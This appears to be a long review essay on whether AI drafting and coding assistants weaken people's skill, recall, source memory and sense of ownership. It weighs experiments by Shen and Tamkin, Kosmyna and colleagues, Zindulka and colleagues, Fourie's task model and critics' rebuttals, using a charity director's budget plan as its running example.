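Programming is the best-studied job in which people now supervise AI output. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior developers to build two features with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. In a quiz straight afterwards, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on finding errors, the skill a supervisor most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

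The developers did worse with AI even though they knew a quiz was coming. This may be because the researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could.

Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, describes how the researchers sorted people in the AI group by watching recordings of their screens:

| How the developer used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
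| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, ended by delegating | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny and the developers sorted themselves into them, so the table can't show that asking questions protects learning. The last row is still relevant to AI drafting because those two people started from a complete draft, like the people who delegated everything, but then questioned it until they understood it. If a larger trial found the same result, it would weaken the critics' case against starting from a finished draft, but not the case against accepting one without questioning it.

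The experiment by Oertel and colleagues instead measures how well people know a particular piece of work. Participants searched for errors in code they had written, code they had produced with an assistant and code they had never seen. They found 88.5% of the errors in their own code, 80% in the assisted code and 66.9% in the unseen code. People who work with an assistant therefore seem to know the result less well than if they had written it themselves, but better than if they had never seen it. Memory accounts for part of the difference. Participants said they had recognised 59% of the errors they found in their own code by remembering the original, against 34% in the assisted code.

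The assistant still saved time overall. It cut the average writing time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, and the later search took only half a minute longer. The drawback was the errors people missed. They didn't spend the saved time on extra checks, and screen recordings showed about as much testing with the assistant as without it. Ten participants admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self". Three participants who saw little or no difference on these small tasks expected a bigger one on larger tasks, which the experiment did not include.

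### Calculators, short tests and giving up

Defenders of AI can point out that people have had similar worries about earlier tools. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of calculators in classrooms, Hembree and Dessart's (1986) of 79 studies and Ellington's (2003) of 54, which both found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. An analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older participants found a lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used more technology, though cognitive decline may also lead people to give technology up. But people who habitually navigate by GPS have worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

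The calculator studies are the best evidence against a general rule that tools make people worse at thinking. But a calculator does the long division and leaves the pupil to work out what to divide by what, while a generative model can do both. Margondai and colleagues give this as the main reason why generative AI might have a different effect, though they call it a hypothesis with early and limited support. The mathematics experiment fits the hypothesis, because the tutor that left pupils to find the solution did not harm their exam results.

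Most of the experiments are also very short. Liu and colleagues tested people as soon as they removed the assistant, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it accumulates with daily use. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) tested 55 participants straight after a programming session and again 48 hours later. Those who had worked without AI scored higher on a retention quiz both times. When participants were asked to recall a line from their own program, the share who could recall nothing was 4% at both tests in the group without AI, but rose from 24% to 41% in the AI group. However, the group without AI had worked nearly twice as long on one of the tasks (11.4 minutes against 5.9), which may explain part of the difference.

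Another experiment with a delayed test found the opposite. In this study by Contractor and Reyes, which Riva and colleagues review, undergraduates who learned an unfamiliar topic with ordinary generative AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on unaided tests, and the gain was still there a week later. Students who had the AI explain concepts retained more than those who had it write for them. An AI tutor designed around active learning taught 194 physics students more, in less time, than a good class did. The customer-support agents kept part of their gains when the AI was down, perhaps because, as Tsipursky suggests, they could see how a customer reacted to each suggested reply. These results show that using AI does not always wear down skill.

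Lost motivation could instead explain the worse results. People who have just had instant answers may find three more fractions tedious and stop trying, without having lost any ability. Liu and colleagues think something like this happens. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do.

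In the second fractions experiment, the AI group solved about 79% of the problems they attempted and the control group about 83%. Skipping therefore accounts for some of the gap, though probably less than half. The rest may not be lost skill either, because a bored person can also attempt a problem carelessly and get it wrong. The distinction matters at work, because an employee could get over boredom by the next morning but would have to practise to regain a skill.

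Self-selection complicates some of the other evidence. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The researchers randomised what the help cost, but each person decided whether to take it. The experiment shows more clearly that people did worse alone than their results with AI suggested.

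### A theory of knowledge collapse

All these studies look at individuals. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to explore what could happen to the knowledge that a whole community shares. They did not estimate the model from data, so it shows what could follow from certain assumptions, not what is happening.

In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how stock markets work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can bear. Each is more useful to someone who has the other, and people acquire both through the same effort. The charity director, for instance, would learn about her own programmes by working out where to cut, and also something about how charities cope with losing a grant. The general knowledge spreads to others when she talks to them, but she gets very little of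 the benefit they receive, so she doesn't consider it when deciding how much effort to make.

Suppose an AI gives her good advice about her own charity. She sensibly makes less effort, and her decision improves. But she and everyone like her now add less to the common stock of general knowledge, which needs constant renewal because the world keeps changing. The stock begins to shrink, and because general knowledge makes private effort worthwhile, people then make even less effort. Below a critical level, knowledge and effort keep reducing each other until no general knowledge remains. The personal advice is then useless too, because nobody knows enough to apply it.

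In the model, collapse occurs only if people cut their effort sharply when AI improves and its advice is accurate enough to tempt them. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary from the institute that published the paper, adds that where people have to keep learning, as in professions with mandatory training, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it. Better ways of pooling what people learn always help. More accurate AI helps up to a point and then does harm, so Acemoglu and colleagues arrive at a policy in which governments would suspend such AI until general knowledge had recovered and then cap its accuracy permanently.

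The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. If AI itself produces new general knowledge, the stock of it may shrink without vanishing. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model consists of identical cohorts with no overlapping generations, and argues that including older people would change its central results. A junior planner, for example, learns a good deal from a colleague who has seen three reorganisations fail. But if Bainbridge is right, the junior planner will understand little of what that colleague tells her unless she does some of the work herself.

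### From fractions to strategy papers

This evidence counts against AI drafting only if people get better at planning by practising it, which is less obvious than it is for fractions. Liu's participants saw the correct solution as soon as they got one wrong, and a programmer can run her code. A manager who writes a three-year plan waits three years to find out whether it was any good, and by then a recession or a new competitor may have affected the result more than she did. If Bainbridge is right that people need feedback to learn, many managers may have learned little from writing plans, and would lose little by having a model draft them. But a graduate whose boss comments on every draft gets feedback within days, and he learns much less from it if a model wrote the draft.

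For AI drafting to wear down planners' skill, they must also be getting useful practice from drafting. Shell's managers discovered that their goals conflicted by answering questions, and Mintzberg thinks companies learn much of their strategy by solving problems as they come up. A planner who still visits customers and argues with the finance director keeps practising those parts of the job, whoever writes the document. The pupils with the open chatbot, by contrast, could hand over the whole exercise.

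The risk of losing skill also depends on how often people write plans. Consultants, policy analysts and grant writers, who draft every week, have more practice to lose than a head of department who writes one strategy a year. New recruits in those jobs are the most likely never to develop the skill at all, which is known as never-skilling. Researchers have begun to test how people, including patent lawyers, write after the AI is taken away, but most of the evidence on skill still comes from other kinds of work.

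Finally, losing a skill matters only if someone still needs it. Few people mind being slow at long division, because a calculator is always available and practically always right. AI models are nearly always available too, so the case for keeping up one's planning skills depends mostly on how often the models are wrong and whether anyone would notice. In the code experiment, the errors made programs misbehave, and there was a fixed number to find. The charity's 15% cut to every programme contains no error of that kind, and none of these experiments tested whether a director who had never written a plan herself would see what is wrong with it.

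## The case that a machine-written draft leaves the thinking intact

Critics of AI drafting hold that people think through a plan by drafting it (claim 1), that people who receive a finished draft do less of this thinking (claim 2), that prompting and checking don't replace it (claim 3), and that decisions and later action suffer (claim 4). The case for harm depends on all four claims, so defenders need to refute only one. Defenders attack different claims with separate arguments, so a reader can reject what they say about office rituals and still accept what they say about people writing in a second language.

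### An early experiment on speed and quality

Most defenders start from measured benefits. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, with an incentive to do them well. A randomly chosen half had access to ChatGPT. They took 40% less time on average than the rest, and their texts scored 18% higher. The gap between stronger and weaker workers also narrowed. Two weeks later, the ChatGPT group was twice as likely as the control group to report using it in their real jobs, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023).

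Models write far better now than the early tool in this experiment, so these percentages don't show what a manager would gain today. The experiment also measured only the time and the text, not what the writers understood about their subject afterwards. The Groningen experiment suggests that a text's grade is no guide to how well its writer understands the subject.

Both sides can cite evidence on how the ChatGPT group worked. A summary of the working paper, which covered 444 people, reports that the tool mostly replaced effort, and that work shifted from rough drafting towards generating ideas and editing. But Mollick (2024), in *AI's ability to write for us*, notes that the vast majority of participants didn't edit the output at all. Both could be true if a minority did most of the editing, or if generating ideas took a larger share of a much shorter total time. Either way, the time saved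 could have come from typing or from thinking, and defenders of AI drafting need a reason to believe it came mostly from typing.

### Writing as seven tasks

Johan Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, offers such a reason. Fourie, an economist at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, argues that people who say "writing is thinking" are talking about at least seven tasks at once, and that only some of them form the writer's judgement. He has scholars in mind, but his list also fits the charity director who must cut £60,000:

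| Task | In the director's plan | Fourie's view of handing it over |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription: putting settled content into sentences | Turning "keep mentoring whole, cut debt advice" into two readable pages | Often fine |
| Externalisation: making a vague idea explicit enough to inspect | Saying for the first time which programme matters most | Risky for anyone still learning or discovering, because the task forms judgement |
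| Generating candidates | Listing other ways to save the money | Useful only to someone with criteria for comparing them |
| Revision and criticism | Noticing that two promises to donors conflict | People and AI may do this well together |
| Selection and verification | Choosing the cut and checking the figures | The author stays accountable |
| Narrative design | Presenting the cut as a setback or as a return to the mission | Part of judgement, because it changes what readers believe |
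| Deliberate practice | Getting better at next year's plan | This year's document can't show what the practice was worth |

If Fourie is right, claim 1 is too broad. A director who has already made her choice and written it down in six rough lines loses little when a model expands them into two pages.

He concedes a good deal on the second task, though. He imagines a historian with two possible explanations of her archive, a familiar one and an unusual one that accounts for an awkward document the familiar one can't. If she asks a model for a draft before putting the problem into her own words, she will probably get a clear version of the familiar explanation. She can still edit it, but, like the lawyer in Martin's First Draft Trap, she is no longer building her own account.

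Fourie turns the concession into a small model. It treats judgement as a stock that fades without use and grows with practice:

next year's judgement = (1 − δ) × this year's judgement + L(g, r, v, f)

Here δ is the rate of fading and L is what practice adds. Practice consists of generating one's own account (g), revising it (r), verifying it (v) and getting feedback from others (f). A model that supplies a finished answer can displace all four, while one that criticises the writer's own attempt does not displace g and may add to r and f. The total value of a piece of writing is the quality of today's text plus ω times next year's judgement, where ω is the weight given to the future. An editor assessing a single submission can set ω near zero, but a university teaching first-year students can't. The charity director shouldn't either, since another £20,000 may disappear in the autumn.

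A writer using AI to draft can therefore delegate the wording but write the first statement of the problem herself, or she can delegate both. Fourie defends delegating the wording alone and warns against delegating both. He discloses in a footnote that he used several models to draft and revise the paper.

Critics can reply that composing and judging can't be separated so cleanly. The economist Deirdre McCloskey argued in 1985 that an author discovers the details of an argument only by writing them out, and often finds a fundamental flaw in it while doing so. Fourie accepts that writing forms content, and he admits he can't answer her doubt that easier drafting leaves judging unchanged, as his model assumes. He thinks the two are easy to separate when someone is writing up a standard method, and hardest to separate when the argument is original and the evidence is still in dispute. A strategy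 for an uncertain market is much more like the original argument, so his defence applies best to the least important parts of a plan.

He describes a test that could prove him wrong. Some authors would receive a generated draft first, and others would get help only after their own attempt. Later, everyone would work on new problems without the tool. If the draft-first group did as well as the other group and stayed no closer to the first draft's framing, the harms he worries about would be small. Nobody has run this test on scholars or people who write strategy papers.

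### Choosing and judging instead of composing

Another defence accepts that AI does the composing and holds that people then think about other things. Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, calls this a shift from production to "critical integration" in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Integration means deciding where in a job to use AI, telling it what to do and fitting the result into everything else. It is critical because a person with expertise assesses the output, for instance by checking facts. Sarkar compares this to what others have called a sandwich, in which human prompting and editing surround the machine's part, but he also includes rethinking the whole way of working in light of what the AI gets right and wrong. If this is as demanding as composing, claim 3 is false.

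His evidence comes from people who describe how their work changed. Programmers had to learn how finely to break down a request and when the assistant was likely to help. Visual artists said the model could produce images they couldn't, but that turning these into art took human intention. In a study by Singh and colleagues, story writers called the AI creative but still felt that the stories were theirs, because they had made so many decisions about what to use.

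The story writers' task is the closest to office work, but they got suggestions while they wrote and had to fit each one into a story already under way. A manager who receives a complete plan can accept it in a single decision. Critics can also draw much of their reply from later work by a team that includes Sarkar. In the blog post *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, Sarkar, Rintel and colleagues worry that an office worker who has AI answer her email, write her report and make her slides becomes a "professional validator of robots' opinions".

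Larsen-Ledet (2026), in *Generative AI at Work*, gives another reason to doubt that the effort people put into prompting goes into thinking. She distinguishes mundane articulation, the rote work of giving the model the background it needs, from productive articulation, which helps people reflect on and refine their objectives. A director who spends an hour uploading budgets and explaining what the charity does has worked hard but is no closer to choosing between mentoring and debt advice.

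The quantitative evidence is thin. Kewenig and colleagues cite an analysis of real conversations in which the model made 11% to 26% of the contributions that shaped the goal, which they take to mean that users overestimate their own part. But users presumably still did most of the goal-shaping, as Sarkar would predict. They also cite a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time with AI without any detectable change in their mix of tasks. Margondai and colleagues similarly find that the move towards specifying and verifying shows up in experiments but barely in labour-market data. People may also resist the thinking when a tool demands it. Fourie describes an experiment on nutrition decisions in which participants who had to think analytically about an AI's recommendation relied on it less when it was wrong, but disliked the interfaces that made them do this.

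Sarkar himself acknowledges that critical integration may be only a "stepping stone" to tools that need less and less human involvement. That possibility looks more pressing now that people give AI agents long, multi-step jobs. Kewenig and colleagues note that such jobs leave fewer chances to intervene.

This needs a better test than asking people whether they still feel in charge. A study could give managers a brief with two conflicting goals, like the charity's, and have them write a plan either by hand or with AI. Researchers could then check the logs to see who first raised each goal and option in the final plan, and count how many managers in each group noticed and resolved the conflict.

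### Documents that were already rituals

Some defenders of AI drafting doubt that the writing it replaces involved much thinking. In *Setting time on fire and the temptation of The Button* (2023), written just after Google added a "Help me write" button to its word processor, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school argues that much office writing is meant to take time, because the time spent is what it communicates. A professor's letter of recommendation, for example, shows an employer that somebody cared enough to write it. When Mollick had GPT-4 write one for an invented student, the result was better than most of the letters he receives. His other examples include performance reviews, grant applications and strategic memos.

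Organisational theorists call some of this work "mere ceremony". If head office demands an annual plan from every department and files the plans unread, a department head who has a model write hers skips only an afternoon's typing. For documents like this, claim 1 fails because nobody was thinking when they wrote them, and claim 4 fails because no decision depends on the result. Mollick sees a chance for organisations to drop the ceremony.

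He only partly sides with the defenders, however. He grants in the essay that people may not think problems through as deeply when they start from a generated draft, and he is firmer about this in the 2024 version, part of his book *Co-Intelligence*. He still writes recommendation letters by hand, though he wonders whether that does his students a disservice.

His main example, the recommendation letter, also has a weakness. Mollick says a professor has to understand the student and decide how the student's strengths match the job before she can write a good letter. The employer may want the letter only as a sign of effort, but the professor still has to think to write it. Likewise, writing an annual plan that nobody reads could be the only time all year that a department head asks what her department is for. People who decide that a document is a ritual also often have a motive to do so,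 because they would rather not write it.

How much office writing is ritual could be tested fairly easily. A company could ask managers what they intend to do next year before they start on the annual plan, randomly assign half to write the plan themselves and half to generate it, and ask again afterwards. If the managers who wrote their own plans changed their intentions no more often than the others, the writing didn't help them plan. The company would also need to check whether anyone had used the plans, since a document can matter to its readers even if its writer learned nothing from writing it.

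### More versions to choose from

Even if people learn less from each machine-written draft, as critics argue, they might still make better decisions because they can look at more drafts. Claim 4 would then be false even if the first three claims were true.

Fourie treats drafting as a search problem, in which a writer examines as many versions of her argument as she has time for and keeps the best. The number she can examine is her total hours divided by the hours it takes to write and check each version. If she has 40 hours, and each version takes seven hours to write and one to check, she can examine five. If a model cuts the writing to one hour, she can examine 20.

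The gains shrink as the number of drafts grows. If a draft's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, then on average a single draft scores 50, the best of five about 83, and the best of 20 about 95. Even if drafts took no time to produce, she couldn't check more than 40 of them, because each needs an hour of checking.

For the charity director, the variety of drafts may matter more than the number. By lunch she could have one plan that protects mentoring and another that protects debt advice, and comparing them might show her the conflict she would have missed in a single draft.

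This holds only if the versions really differ and she can tell which is better, and neither is certain. Versions from the same model tend to resemble each other, so the best of 20 is not as good as the arithmetic suggests. She may also judge the others against the first draft. Fourie shows that if she unknowingly favours versions that resemble it, extra versions can even make her choice worse, because they give her more chances to pick a familiar answer. In a 1991 experiment he cites, engineers who saw an example solution copied its flaws, including ones the researchers had warned them about.

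People may also stop revising because, as Fourie points out, effort now weighs more heavily on them than a benefit later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another version takes two hours now and brings an improvement worth two and a half hours later. A patient person carries on. Someone who values later benefits at only 70% of present ones puts the improvement at 1.75 hours, less than the two it takes, and accepts the draft she has. AI lets her stop at once with a presentable plan, where before she would have had none. The word processor is a discouraging precedent. It made revision much easier, and writers did revise more, but a larger share of their changes left the meaning as it was.

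To find out who is right, researchers would need to count how many substantially different plans managers compare when drafts are easy to produce. They would also need judges who don't know which managers used AI to rate the decision in each manager's chosen plan. Grades for AI-written business plans can't answer this question because they measure the quality of what the model wrote, not how well a person chose from it.

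### Writing in a second language

The argument about second languages is narrower but, for the people it covers, probably the defenders' best. Fourie describes a researcher with good data who needs three hours to write a page of publishable English that a native speaker could write in one. The extra two hours don't reflect the quality of her ideas. In a survey of researchers in eight countries, among those with one English-language publication, people from countries with moderate or low English proficiency were about 2.5 times as likely as native speakers to say that a journal had rejected their work because of their English. A manager in Warsaw who has to send her strategy to a head office in London is in the same position. She can do all her thinking in Polish and leave the English to a model, so claim 2 is false in her case.

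Fourie reports an analysis of more than two million scientific preprints, papers that authors post before publication. Researchers' estimated output rose by 36% to 60%, depending on the repository, after they began to show signs of using AI. On two of the three repositories, it rose by about 89% for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions. For those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it rose by 24% to 46%.

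He doesn't rely on these figures, for good reasons. In one test, programs that detect machine-written text wrongly flagged most essays by non-native writers, so part of the difference between the groups may be detector error. The analysis also dates a researcher's adoption of AI from the first flagged paper. Researchers are more likely to have a paper flagged in a month when they post several, so even flags placed at random produce a similar jump in output. Most importantly, a count of papers doesn't show whether the arguments improved.

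Experiments on hiring and start-up investment get closer to that. Access to ChatGPT made applicants' essays and pitches less informative overall, and evaluators became 4% to 9% less accurate at picking the stronger candidates. Accuracy went up for applicants from non-English-speaking countries, though, because imperfect English had been hiding how good some of them were.

Critics worry that a model asked only to improve the English may also change the content. In one experiment, suggestions from a Western-trained model made the writing of participants in India more Western in style and less specific to their own culture. Researchers could check how common this is by having people set out their argument in their first language, then asking bilingual readers which claims disappeared or changed in the English version.

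### Goals that somebody else set

The argument that people find their goals by writing depends on the assumption that it matters where a goal comes from. Most employees work towards goals that someone else chose, and often work hard at them. If people can commit to a goal they had no part in making, claim 4 is much weaker.

Psychologists once had a serious dispute about whether goals work better when people help to set them. Gary Latham's experiments suggested that assigned goals worked just as well, while Miriam Erez's suggested that taking part made a considerable difference to commitment and performance. In 1988 they published four experiments, designed together with Edwin Locke as mediator, to find out why their results differed. The main reason was that Erez had told her participants their goal in a few words, whereas Latham had also given reasons for it. On this evidence, if a director's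 trustees tell her to protect the mentoring scheme and explain why, she will be about as committed to doing so as if she had reached that view herself.

*It was science at its best*, a look back at the dispute from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes other differences that the researchers considered. Erez had worked in Israel and Latham mostly in North America. Erez had also let half of her participants set their own goals before she assigned new ones, and commitment was higher in the other half. The researchers guessed that participants who had set their own goals felt misled, especially when the new goals were very high.

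This last result makes it harder to defend AI drafting with these experiments. People accepted an assigned goal most readily when they hadn't formed one of their own, and a director who asks a model for a plan before deciding anything is in that position. She may commit fully to a 15% cut in every programme because the draft gives fluent reasons for it. The critics' complaint was that nobody at the charity had chosen what she was committed to, and her commitment doesn't answer it. The assigned goals in these experiments were also targets for how much to get done, which a person can adopt without weighing one good cause against another. And when trustees explain a goal, someone can go back and ask them what they meant.

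A direct test would randomly assign managers to work towards goals they had written themselves, goals a superior had explained to them, or goals a model had written and justified. Measuring effort alone over the following months would only repeat the 1988 result, so the researchers would also have to change the circumstances partway through, as the autumn cut does to the charity, and see which managers could work out what their goal now required.

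## What writers know and feel about text that AI drafted

If claim 2 is right, and people who receive a finished draft do less of the thinking, they should understand the final document less well than people who wrote it themselves. Several teams have tested something close to this by asking writers about their own texts. But the teams asked different questions, and a writer's answer to one is a poor predictor of her answer to another.

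Suppose the charity director sends her trustees a two-page plan that a model drafted, and the chair calls her the next morning. He might ask what the plan says about the lunch club, which tests her recall of the text. He might ask whether the even 15% cut was her idea or the model's, which tests her source memory, or memory of who contributed what. He might ask why she didn't protect mentoring, or what she would do if the charity lost another £20,000, which tests her comprehension. Or he might ask whether the plan feels like hers, a feeling psychologists call psychological ownership.

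She could recite a paragraph without understanding it, or understand the plan thoroughly without remembering a sentence of it or whose idea the even cut was. She could also feel that the plan is entirely hers and still be unable to answer when the chair asks about the £20,000. Claim 2 is about comprehension, which is the hardest of the four to measure and the one researchers have measured least.

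### Quoting from an essay minutes after writing it

The experiment that drew the most attention measured recall. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab randomly divided 54 people into three groups of 18. Most were students at universities in and around Boston, and their average age was 23. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could search the web but not use AI, and the third had no tools. They stayed in the same groups for three sessions. In each session, they had 20 minutes to write an essay on a new question from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, such as whether loyalty requires unconditional support. After each essay, an interviewer asked them to quote any sentence of it from memory and to say how much of the essay was theirs.

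| People out of 18 | ChatGPT | Web search | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted correctly, session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Quoted correctly, session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 1 | 9 | 6 | 16 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 2 | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Claimed full ownership, session 3 | 12 | 17 | 18 |

In the first session, nobody in the ChatGPT group could correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had finished minutes earlier. By the second session they knew the question was coming, and 14 of the 18 could do it. The remaining differences between groups in sessions 2 and 3 could easily be due to chance, because the groups were so small. Expecting a test similarly helped the students in the picture-copying experiments. People who write with AI can apparently remember the text if they have a reason to, but they don't pick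 it up without trying, as other writers do.

The groups' claims of ownership did not match how well they recalled their essays. In the first session, 15 of the 18 people in the search group could quote their essays, but fewer people in that group claimed full ownership than in the ChatGPT group. By the third session, according to Kosmyna and colleagues, the ChatGPT group was mostly copying and pasting with little editing, yet 12 of its members said the essay was entirely their own.

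At least at first, some people in that group used ChatGPT mainly for grammar and transitions, and three used it only to translate. The results therefore mix people who had ChatGPT write their essays with people who had it tidy their own writing.

The researchers also recorded brain activity with an EEG headset, which picks up electrical signals through the scalp. They estimated how strongly the signal at each of 32 points influenced the signal at the others, and called this connectivity. It was highest in people with no tools, 34% to 48% lower in total among the searchers, and up to 55% lower in the ChatGPT group in some low-frequency networks. The researchers took this as a sign that people engage less with the task when they have more outside help. But composing sentences and pasting them are different activities, so one would expect different brain signals whether or not the writer understands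 the essay.

### "Cognitive debt" and its critics

The researchers called the harm they suspected "cognitive debt". Oertel and colleagues trace the metaphor to Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping unfinished code to borrowing, because the programmer saves time now but loses time later. To show that using AI creates such a debt, researchers need to find that people do worse after they stop using it.

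A fourth session was meant to show this. Nine people from the ChatGPT group and nine from the group without tools returned, swapped conditions, and each rewrote an essay on a topic they had already covered. Seven of the nine people in one group could quote correctly from their new essay, compared with one of nine in the other.

The paper is inconsistent about which half was which. In the results section, the people who failed were those now using ChatGPT for the first time. In the discussion, they were the former ChatGPT users, who had just written an essay unaided. If the discussion is right, three sessions with ChatGPT left people unable to remember even their own writing, which would be striking evidence of a debt. If the results section is right, the former ChatGPT users recovered as soon as they wrote for themselves, and their recall showed no debt. The results section seems more believable,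 because it matches the first session, when people who wrote without tools had no trouble quoting.

The confusion doesn't affect another finding from the fourth session. All nine people who had written without tools recognised all three questions they had written about before, but only three of the nine former ChatGPT users did. The ChatGPT users may have formed a weaker lasting memory of the topics, but the groups were too small to establish this and included only people who happened to be available to return.

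Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, set out the problems in detail, including the contradiction about the fourth session. They calculate that the design needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. The small sample hardly affects the first-session quoting result, because a gap of 0 against 16 out of 18 is far too large to be chance. It does affect the fourth session and the comparisons of essays on a single topic, some of which rest on two to four essays per group.

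The brain results have more serious problems. Kosmyna and colleagues appear to have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without making clear how they corrected for the number. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise would produce about 50 false positives. The pattern was also less uniform than the summary suggests. In the beta band, one of the EEG frequency ranges, more of the significant differences favoured the ChatGPT group (58) than the group without tools (49). Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity could reflect a shift of attention, a change of strategy or less motivation.

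Their most important objection for claim 2 is that being able to quote a sentence from an essay is different from understanding the essay. Part of the quoting gap may come from the prose, since a model's sentences may be more complex and so harder to memorise. One member of the ChatGPT group complained of this. The interviewers also asked everyone to summarise the main points or arguments of their essay, which is a much closer test of comprehension, but the paper reports no results for that question.

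Stanković and colleagues also point out that the searchers quoted their own essays as well as the people with no tools did, which doesn't fit the idea that memory suffers in proportion to how much help people get. A simpler explanation would be that people remember sentences they composed, and the searchers still composed theirs. On that reading, the experiment shows that people who paste text won't know its wording, but it gives little evidence of whether they understand the argument.

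### Whose idea it was

Source memory matters in planning because a director who knows that the even cut came from the model can go back and question it, but she has less reason to if she remembers it as her own conclusion. Psychologists already knew that people remember things better when they produce them themselves, and that people who work closely with others sometimes claim their partners' ideas by mistake. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested whether these effects also occur when people work with a chatbot.

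The researchers recruited 184 adults online in Britain and the United States and gave each of them eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. For each problem, participants entered five ideas of one to three words, then wrote a sentence explaining each idea. They had a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so the idea, the sentence, both or neither could come from it. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste its text instead of typing their own.

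About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each one, they said whether they remembered working on it, whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, and whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the study would test their memory. The table gives the researchers' statistical estimates of how often participants answered correctly.

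| Where the idea came from | Where the sentence came from | Remembered working on it | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self | Self | 98% | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Self | 97% | 38% | 79% |
| Self | AI | 95% | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 88% | 79% | 89% |

When people took an idea from the chatbot and explained it in their own words, they misremembered the idea as their own more than half the time. They identified the source correctly far more often when the chatbot had supplied both the idea and the sentence, but these were also the items they were most likely to forget having worked on at all.

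Participants also overestimated, by about 12%, how many ideas they had attributed correctly. When they had written a sentence themselves using the chatbot's idea, they were, if anything, slightly more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. So the director couldn't judge which ideas were hers by how certain she felt.

The correct answers overstate how much people remembered. Using a model that separates memory from guessing, Zindulka and colleagues estimate that participants who recognised an item remembered the source of its idea only 39% of the time, and the source of its sentences 62% of the time. Many used clues in the writing, and 58% mentioned style, such as tone or grammar. This helps explain why they did better on sentences, since a three-word idea has no style to recognise.

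This result raises a problem for some of the advice that critics of AI drafting give. Martin, for example, wants lawyers to choose among three framings from a model before they start writing. A lawyer who does this puts the AI's idea into her own words, and that is the combination whose source people remembered worst. If she weighed the three framings carefully, forgetting where her choice came from may do little harm. But if she picked one in a hurry and wrote ten pages about it, she could easily come to believe that she had reasoned her way to it.

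People probably remember where ideas came from better at work than they did in the experiment. Participants had no stake in reducing plastic waste and handled 40 short ideas in a little over an hour, whereas the director has one plan, cares about it, and may still have her notes or the conversation with the model. The researchers also didn't include a human partner for comparison, so they can't say whether a chatbot confuses people more than a colleague would. Source memory doesn't measure comprehension either, since people usually forget who taught them something but still understand it.

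### Whether the text feels like one's own

Some of the best evidence on felt ownership comes from an experiment that Yidan Yin of Penn State and three colleagues published in *Scientific Reports*, with about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes the experiment for the university. Participants did a short writing task suited to their occupation, either without AI, by working with AI to develop their own ideas, or by copying and pasting what the AI produced. They all then did another task without AI.

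People who pasted in AI text felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than people who wrote by hand. They also rated the work nearly 10% less meaningful and were nearly 10% less confident that they could do such a task unaided. People who worked with the AI on their own ideas scored about the same as those who wrote by hand. But the people who pasted enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result, by up to 29%.

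The satisfaction reversed in the second task, which everyone did without AI. The people who had pasted were 21% less satisfied with what they produced than those who had written by hand throughout, and their confidence and sense of meaning also stayed lower. Yin's explanation is that people enjoy not having to make an effort, become reluctant to do the task themselves, and see at first hand that the AI could replace them. The researchers take the lower ratings as a sign that going back to unaided work doesn't easily undo the damage. That goes further than the data, since the whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes. People might think less of their own paragraph just after seeing a machine produce a slicker one, and feel better about it the next day.

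The drop in ownership is hardly surprising either, because the researchers had told these people to copy and paste. Stanković and colleagues make the same point about the MIT essays. A writer who says a text isn't really hers may just be accurately describing who wrote it. More usefully, people who worked on their own ideas with AI didn't feel this loss, so using AI needn't make work feel less like one's own.

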